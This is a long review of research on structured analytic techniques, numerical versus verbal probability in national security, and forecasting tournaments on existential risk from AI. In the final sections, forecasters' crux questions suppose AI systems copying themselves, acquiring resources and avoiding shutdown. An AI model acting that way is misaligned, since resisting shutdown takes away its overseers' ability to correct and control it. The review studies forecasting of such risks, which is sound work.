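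In the experiments by Mandel and by Karvetski, the researchers supplied the complete list of hypotheses, so neither tested Heuer's first step, drawing up that list. ACH seems most likely to reveal something new at that step, such as the possibility that India was hiding its preparations. The experiments mostly tested the scoring, which is probably the weakest part of the method. Analysts also worked alone, while Heuer recommended that a group draw up the list.

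### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, which is impossible if the man belongs to exactly one tribe. The smallest correction takes five points off each answer, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Correcting every analyst's answers this way reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original. Groups of only three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

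The 61% is less impressive than it sounds because averaging also greatly improved random answers, by bringing them close to 25% for each tribe. An analyst who copied the tribes' shares of the population would have scored about 0.10, almost as well as the 50 analysts combined, but would have put the wrong tribe first. Averaging the real answers also brought the tribes closer to the correct order, which averaging random answers did not do, so the analysts did have some knowledge that averaging made easier to see.

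This benefit requires numbers, because nobody can average "likely", "possible" and "quite possible", or tell whether they add up to more than 100%. But no single analyst's numbers have to be good, and getting the benefit takes much less effort than training everyone in an eight-step method.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein promoted the technique in *Harvard Business Review*, where he said in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that it helps teams find problems early and makes people who are overinvested in a project less reckless. He also cited a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, a chapter of an online text, that the researchers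 had not assessed the quality of the reasons.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) is the best-known direct test of the premortem. In the study, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. This does not show that the students' lower confidence was more accurate.

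Lower confidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster was overconfident. Suppose a manager gives a project a 90% chance of success, then lowers her estimate to 60% after a premortem. If such projects succeed 60% of the time, her expected Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24. If they succeed 90% of the time, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.18.

Intelligence agencies have reason to worry about methods that lower analysts' confidence. Mandel and colleagues cite research showing that analysts' strategic forecasts tend to be underconfident, and that moving their probabilities further from 50% improves calibration. Heuer says that ACH commonly makes analysts less sure of what they thought they knew. He calls the added uncertainty frustrating but thinks it may reflect the situation accurately. For an analyst who is already too cautious, though, it would make calibration worse. A premortem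 may still be worth an hour if it uncovers a specific problem that someone can fix, but a fall in confidence isn't evidence that it has. Veinott (2020) says there are still few controlled experiments on ways of evaluating plans.

### The case for transparency

Supporters of structured techniques can accept most of these results and say that accuracy was never the only aim. Heuer wrote that ACH cannot guarantee a correct answer but does "guarantee an appropriate process of analysis". ACH also leaves an audit trail, so a colleague who disagrees can point to the disputed cell in the matrix. This claim is reasonable, since Mandel's three imaginary analysts would soon discover by comparing their matrices that they differed only in how readily they gave a rating of −2.

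Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that none of the agencies they contacted routinely measured such benefits, and then made a small attempt to do so themselves. They read 63 papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the American intelligence agencies as a whole. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique. These generally covered a wider range of outcomes and made their reasoning clearer, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue.

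This is weak evidence, as the reviewers acknowledge. They relied on their own opinions, did not examine accuracy, and could not tell whether the techniques had improved the papers or better analysts had chosen to use them. Most of the papers that described alternative futures also failed to explain how the writers had arrived at them, even though the techniques are meant to increase transparency. None of the 18 visibly used ACH. If other writers used it without showing the matrix, their readers had no audit trail.

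An audit trail is also useful only if it records the reasoning that led to the conclusion. In Dhami and colleagues' study, analysts skipped steps, and the ACH group's evidence ratings had little connection with the accuracy of its answers. A tidy matrix could therefore persuade a reader that the analyst had weighed evidence she had only listed.

Researchers could test transparency more easily than accuracy, because they wouldn't need to know what a foreign government was really planning. They could plant a mistake in an intelligence assessment, give it to some readers as a matrix and to others as an ordinary essay, and count how many in each group found the mistake.

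## Numbers against words in national security judgments

ACH changes how analysts handle evidence, so tests of it reveal little about the effect of the number itself. Three studies led by Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, come closer to isolating that effect. The studies, which respond to a much older concern, compare percentages with words such as "likely" on the same kinds of question.

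### A "fair chance" and a "serious possibility"

Before President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, he asked the heads of the American armed services to evaluate the plan. They privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance" of success. The general who drafted the report said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story, from a book by Peter Wyden, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

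The 30% comes from an account published eighteen years later, so the story is a weaker argument for numbers than it seems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no percentage in their memorandum, but they did give Kennedy other reasons for doubt. They wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that they knew the invaders' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy concentrated on the plan's fallback option when he discussed the evaluation with his advisers. He had therefore at least considered failure, and he might have gone ahead even if he had been told there was a 30% chance of success.

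In March 1951, a board that included Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he put the chance of an attack at 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed it was much lower. Within days, Kent asked the other board members the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

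This was a clear process benefit of asking for numbers. The question about odds immediately exposed a disagreement that ordinary discussion had not revealed, even though about twenty experts had worked on the draft and the board had agreed on the wording.

### Official word scales

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that defined a few phrases as ranges of probability. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. He gave up on getting everyone to use an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues.

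In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put percentages in some of its reports. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, recounts that the agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions. A majority of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said that these increased their confidence in the information, but the agency had no evidence that the reports had become more accurate. Several analysts warned that percentages could suggest more precision than a hunch deserved. The practice faded within a few years, after the officials who had pushed for it left. One analyst also blamed poor training and a failure to track which judgments proved right. Without those records, the DIA could not score its judgments, which is one of the main advantages of using numbers.

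Intelligence agencies have mostly settled on words with official probability ranges. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out seven such ranges. The table compares them with an earlier American scale, which spaced similar words evenly along a line.

| Term | Evenly spaced scale | 2015 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 0–14% | 1–5% |
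| Very unlikely | 15–28% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 29–42% | 20–45% |
| Even chance | 43–56% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 57–71% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 72–85% | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 86–100% | 95–99% |

A 90% chance is "almost certain" on the first scale and "very likely" on the second, so a reader has to know which one the writer used. Analysts may not use either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage of them followed the directive's scale. He wants four broader bands instead, because he thinks nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five points.

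### Whether numbers make readers bolder

Officials often defend using words for likelihood by arguing that numbers would make a guess look scientific. Despite its earlier trial, the DIA told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone using percentages for likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), call this the "illusions of rigor" argument and derive three predictions from it. Numbers might make decision-makers more willing to approve a risky action, make good prospects seem better than they are and bad ones worse, or make people less willing to wait for more information.

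The researchers tested these predictions on 407 national security officials at two military colleges and on about half of their 3,017 online respondents. Most of the officials were military officers, typically lieutenant colonels or colonels. Participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to another country's security forces. Some read probabilities in words and others read percentages. Each proposal came in optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions. Participants rated their support for acting and, separately, for waiting for more information, both on seven-point scales.

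In the hostage scenario, the terrorist group ISIS is holding three American aid workers, perhaps in a compound in Syria. The neutral version included these estimates:

| Event | In words | As a number |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% |
| If so, soldiers can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
| American soldiers are hurt or killed | Even chance | 50% |
| Civilians are hurt or killed | Unlikely | 35% |
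| ISIS kills the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95% |

The results did not support any of the three predictions. Numbers did not clearly raise support for action in any version of any scenario, and they mostly lowered it. Among online respondents, average support fell by 0.45 points on the seven-point scale. In a group of 199 officials who read only the neutral hostage scenario, support for action fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

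Among the other 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. Of the nine combinations of scenario and version, only the neutral hostage rescue showed a clear drop. The experiment is fairly good evidence that numbers don't lead officials to take risky action, but the evidence that numbers make them more cautious comes almost entirely from the hostage rescue scenario.

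People who read numbers may have been more cautious simply because they had received worse news. In another part of the study, Friedman and colleagues use earlier research on what people usually mean by such words, which puts "unlikely" at 16%. The numerical version gave civilian casualties a 35% chance. It also made the rescue look worse on the points described as "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain", which the same research puts at 69%, 85% and 86%. Multiplying the first two estimates gives a 52% chance of a successful rescue in the numerical version, compared with about 59% if readers gave the words their usual meanings.

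If so, readers had interpreted the words more optimistically than the official scale defines them, and the numbers corrected this. That would still be an advantage of numbers, but a different one from making people think harder about risk. The researchers leave open whether the added caution reflects careful thought or a dislike of basing decisions on figures. They also note that caution isn't always right, since waiting can be the worse choice.

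### Producing a number

The second experiment studied the people who make the estimates. The 208 officials and the remaining online respondents answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages, and others chose from the seven evenly spaced terms. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers converted each term into the average percentage that number users had given within its band, and rounded the number users' answers in the same way.

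The people who used numbers had worse Brier scores than those who used words, by 14% among officials and 11% online. They also gave more extreme answers. The answers of officials who used numbers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used words.

This can happen because the Brier score penalizes extreme answers heavily when they are wrong. Suppose people feel nearly sure of a group of claims, 70% of which are true. Someone who gives each claim 95% can expect a Brier score of 0.27. Someone who picks "very likely", scored as about 80%, can expect a better score of 0.22. A person choosing a number may start at 100% and come down a little, while the list of words includes a milder option that still sounds confident.

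The weakest participants caused most of the gap, so the result doesn't mean that everyone should avoid numbers. When the researchers left out the worst quarter of participants, the gap shrank to 5% among officials and 3% online. Among the better half, there was no clear difference. The gap also depends on what the words are taken to mean. With the usual meanings from earlier research, it was only 6% among officials and 4% online.

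### How much accuracy words lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues instead started with numerical forecasts and made them vaguer. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project labelled the top 2% of forecasters each year "superforecasters", and most of them stayed well ahead in later years.

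The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of its verbal band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. They also tried three bands, for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two bands, because readers can infer little more from a phrase such as "we assess" than that the writer thinks something is probably true.

| Forecasters | 2015 directive | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
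|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, she scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest equal band, raises her score to 0.005, which is more than twelve times worse but still excellent. The superforecasters' median loss across questions was also much smaller than these averages, at about 10% with seven equal bands.

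For most people, the directive's seven bands lose very little information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues rightly stress that the loss was consistent and would be easy to avoid, but a loss of 0.7% is a weak reason to replace words that have fixed meanings. The case against vaguer language is much stronger. In 2017, for example, American agencies reported "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the previous year's election. Readers could easily have taken these as probabilities, although the directive separates confidence in the evidence from the likelihood of an event. The former analyst's proposal for four bands would probably also discard useful information, particularly from the best forecasters.

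Rounding understates the disadvantage of using words because it assumes that writers and readers agree on what each word means. Kent's board members did not agree even with one another. But rounding can also overstate the disadvantage, because it can't show how the volunteers would have judged if they had used words from the start. The 2017 experiment suggests that some of them would have done better. In the tournament, too, rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates to seven equal bands slightly improved the typical result, probably because it made the estimates less overconfident.

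The researchers also looked at who gained most from precision. Education, mathematical ability and thinking style made almost no difference once they controlled for forecasting skill. People gained more if they had answered more questions, worked in teams or taken an hour of training in probability. Kent's "poets" may therefore have needed practice more than mathematical ability.

### Overconfidence among officials

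The largest of the three studies, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), draws on 63,130 judgments collected from 1,894 officials at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and the rest required forecasts.

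When officials gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 anyone would get by answering 50% every time. The claims they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

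The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two opposite versions added up to 110%, when they should not exceed 100%. This error would be hard to notice if the answers were in words, because "likely" for one version and "even chance" for the other don't obviously conflict.

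Before some surveys, Friedman showed a randomly chosen group of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been. After about two minutes of reading, their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who had not seen the lesson. Most of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. This is encouraging for such a short lesson, but they still did worse than someone who always answers 50%. They also took the survey immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts. Friedman could create the lesson only because earlier officials had given answers that could be scored. The DIA had failed to keep that kind of record in the 1970s.

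Friedman warns that these quick, intuitive answers may not match the judgments in a finished intelligence report. He suggests that an agency's review process may correct people's overconfidence, or even overcorrect it, which might explain why earlier research found that Canadian analysts' forecasts were underconfident.

### Whether the studies conflict

Friedman also reports that officials show similar biases whether they use words or numbers, and that the choice had "no meaningful impact" on his results. His own figures suggest that this conflicts less than it seems to with the 2017 finding that numbers make people more overconfident.

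| Judgment | How often the claim was true |
|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 90% | 58% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| 10% | 32% |

The officials who used words were overconfident, since claims they called "almost certain" were false about a third of the time. But at the high end they did somewhat better than officials who used numbers, and at the low end they did much better. The two findings are compatible, because the 2025 results show that both groups were overconfident, while the 2017 experiment measured which group was more so.

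The table can't establish how large the difference is. The numerical results come from all rounds of the 2025 survey, but only four rounds tested words, and the questions differed between rounds. Some officials may also have used "remote" only for claims they would have put at 1% or 2%, which would make the word users look better than they were. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both include the War College students surveyed in 2015.

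The 2017 experiment gives the better estimate of the size of the difference, because it assigned people at random and gave both groups the same questions. Using words probably reduces overconfidence a little, mainly among people with poor judgment, but leaves most of it in place. Friedman's two-minute lesson improved scores by about 6%, similar to the lower estimates of how much using numbers lowers them. An agency that wants numbers could therefore probably offset much of the harm with training.

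### From hostage rescues to AI regulation

A regulator deciding whether to accept an AI company's risk estimate is somewhat like an official deciding whether to approve a rescue, because both must act on probabilities that someone else produced. The optimistic scenarios are the closest comparison, since false assurance usually comes from a reassuring figure. Numbers didn't increase support for action in those scenarios, which is some reason to doubt that a regulator would accept a risk just because a company had expressed it as a number.

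But that reason is fairly weak. Friedman and colleagues say that their findings don't apply directly outside national security. Their hostage scenario used probabilities between 35% and 95%, which most people can picture, while an AI company might report a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Participants also read bare estimates from analysts with no obvious stake in the decision, whereas a company wants approval and may present its figure with a long model and the names of the experts it consulted. Rae and Alexander worried that this kind of procedure could raise confidence more than it should, and the experiments didn't test that.

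Both versions of the hostage scenario also included a warning that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. Numbers might be more misleading once such warnings get lost. The DIA's readers, who used percentages in their real work, did say that the figures made them more confident. A better test would give regulators the same safety report, with the risk stated either in words or as a very small number and with or without the warnings, and record how often they asked for more evidence.

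The findings about people who produce numbers probably apply beyond officials, because online respondents made similar mistakes. AI specialists who estimate risks are likely to be overconfident too, and those with the poorest judgment may be the most certain. Friedman could correct officials because his questions had known answers, but nobody can score an estimate of a catastrophe that has not happened. Specialists could practise on questions that resolve within months, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test. Nobody has shown that getting better at those questions would improve their estimates of rare disasters.

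## Forecasting tournaments on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked 169 people how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. The participants also answered dozens of questions that would resolve within a few years, so that researchers could later check whether good and bad short-range forecasters hold different views about distant disasters. In 2023 FRI ran a smaller project to find out why 22 people disagreed so strongly about AI. If putting numbers on AI risk exposes hidden assumptions, it should have done so here, because the participants had plenty of time and no company or ministry was waiting for a particular answer.

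### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants. The experts included AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

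The organisers found it hard to reward accuracy, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction and most participants won't live to see 2100. They therefore tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Researchers can score predictions of other people's forecasts immediately, but a participant can accurately predict a consensus that is wrong.

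The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 9% | 1% |
| Experts in the field | 12% | 3% | 20% | 6% |

The median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. FRI reported that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but that ranking depends on measuring the gaps in percentage points. A commenter on the announcement gave median estimates for extinction from nuclear war of 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, again a more than sevenfold difference.

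People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This correlation would be odd if they had judged each technology separately, so many of them were probably also expressing a general view about how fragile civilisation is. Researchers would have had trouble spotting the correlation without numbers to compare.

Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be embarrassed by a bad score. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but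 not about the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, had often waited more than a week for a reply, and felt no connection with a dozen mostly anonymous team-mates. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Both kinds of explanation could be true, but if the mundane kind is the main one, a better-run discussion should bring participants' views closer together.

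The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers asked the question. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about AI. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5% into one in 20 million. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

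### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
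|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On each question, the experts had given the outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four questions were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply those ratios, and the results would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, that language models improved much faster than expected, would affect all four. Together, the results may therefore favour the experts by little more than a single question would, between 2 and 4 to 1. They also concern how fast AI improves, and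 a correct forecast of that doesn't establish whether AI will kill anyone.

Both groups also seem to have underestimated growth in spending on training AI models. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI. Epoch put yearly growth at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' figures ran from 6% to 11% and the experts' from 6% to 20%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, compared with about thirteen months at 91%.

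Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts seem to have expected fast progress in their own fields, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, just as averaging had improved the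 forecasts of Mandel's intelligence analysts. There was still no sign that the median beat the trend formula.

The tournament's organisers most wanted to know whether accurate forecasters gave different estimates of long-run risks. So far, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks are all close to zero. FRI concludes that accuracy on the short-range questions provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe. A worried expert could fairly object that the AI questions should count for more than the ones about hydrogen, but there are only a few AI questions.

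The word "superforecaster" lends authority to a low estimate, which can create false assurance. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on political questions that resolved within two years. Anyone reassured by the 0.38% estimate because it came from superforecasters should be less reassured now that AI progress has surprised superforecasters even more than it surprised the experts.

### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

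Some supporters of tournaments think that making forecasts and seeing the scores might make people less dogmatic, a benefit unrelated to the risk itself. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes examined this idea in a 2019 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*. They reasoned that a tournament makes rival factions turn slogans, such as the claim that a president will either start a ruinous trade war or save the country's factories, into probabilities. People who do this might become more moderate and see their opponents as less extreme. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, cites the paper as showing that taking part reduced polarisation and made people more charitable about their political adversaries.

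Self-selection is a problem for any such finding. People who volunteer for a contest that will expose their mistakes may be less dogmatic than average before it starts, and the most dogmatic may leave once the scores arrive. Measuring the same people before and after the contest addresses the first problem but not the second. The second can be serious, since half of the experts in the XPT left before the end.

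Chen avoided the problem by randomly assigning people to conditions, but his experiment addressed a narrower question. In it, 518 members of the public forecast trends in areas such as climate, the economy and war. They then read forecasts and reasons from five supposed team-mates, which Chen had adapted from experts' real answers. Half saw team-mates who largely agreed with one another, and half saw a wide range of views. Participants could then revise their forecasts, and afterwards rated how warmly they felt towards liberals, moderates and conservatives.

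The range of views made no significant difference to accuracy. People whose team-mates agreed with one another revised their forecasts more often and rated conservatives more warmly than the other group did. They also rated liberals and moderates more warmly, but those differences could easily be due to chance, and one significant result out of three is weak evidence. Still, the result is the opposite of what would be expected if hearing a variety of opinions were what softens political attitudes. Because everyone in the study made forecasts, it can't show whether forecasting itself has any effect.

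### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some critics of the XPT suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the main arguments about AI. FRI's second project gave superforecasters a proper chance to consider them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" people, mostly AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned group.

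The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, most of which had a moderator. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's position. This format removed most of the obstacles that XPT participants had complained about.

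The groups still hardly changed their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that spring.

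This may be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The survey also quotes scholars who had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. But those scholars had studies to learn from, while FRI's participants could not test their forecasts for 2100 by experiment.

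In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Its absence matters because the sceptics tended to reason the other way round, listing the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. A concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi, named the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". An invented example shows how much the choice between them matters.

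| | What the person lists | Chance of each | All five happen | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | Five things that must go wrong | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Concerned participant | Five things that must go right | 95% | 77% | 23% |

The results are very close to the two groups' real medians, although neither person gave an extreme probability for any single step. Careful decomposition can drive the two sides further apart. If each of them found five more steps with the same probabilities, the sceptic's estimate would fall to 0.0001% and the concerned participant's would rise to 40%. The biggest assumption here is the choice of list, which each person makes before writing down a probability, even though decomposition usually gets credit for exposing assumptions.

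### Value of information

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger disputed question. The researchers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and they and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four.

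People often use the word "crux" for anything that would shock them into changing their minds, but an event that almost certainly won't happen is not much use as a guide. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated each question's value of information, which is how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. They measured uncertainty with a standard formula. For an event with probability *p*, it is

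*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

with logarithms to base 10. The result is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

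| | Chance of this case | Alice's estimate of catastrophe | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI shows the behaviour | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| AI doesn't show it | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

Her average uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887, or about 0.2128. Her current uncertainty is 0.2173, so the question's value of information is the difference, 0.0045. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of her uncertainty, so the answer to this question has about 2% of the value of that knowledge.

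That figure is small because Alice will still be very unsure after 2030. The question will move her estimate by several points whichever way it turns out, but the estimate will still be somewhere between 16% and 28%. If the worrying behaviour appears, she will be more unsure than she is now, because 28% is closer to 50%. Even so, her question would have ranked among the concerned group's better cruxes.

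A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a larger chance would already push today's estimate above 0.1%. A small expected change is therefore partly due to arithmetic and doesn't prove that the sceptic is stubborn.

### What the best cruxes revealed

The question that did the most to bring the groups' views closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

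The researchers illustrate its effect with a pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% while Blake barely moves, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR doesn't find them, Yael will come down to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Combining the pair's views, the researchers gave a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities. On average, the gap should shrink to 21.7 points, or by 4.5%. By the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

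The strongest crux should close about a twentieth of the gap, and only because the concerned side would become a little less worried if nothing alarming happened. This would disappoint anyone who expects a crux to make one side concede. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped for a larger effect, though they point out that if any single question could settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

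The weak questions were more informative, because they showed which arguments would not help settle the main dispute. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. Despite this gap, the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe at all on learning the answer. The same was true of whether American economic growth would average 4% a year.

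Participants also discovered that they disagreed about what evidence would mean. People often debate whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, which the project defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The two groups' median probabilities for this were 43% and 2%. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. The concerned group was split six to five, so even people who gave similar estimates were relying on opposite assumptions.

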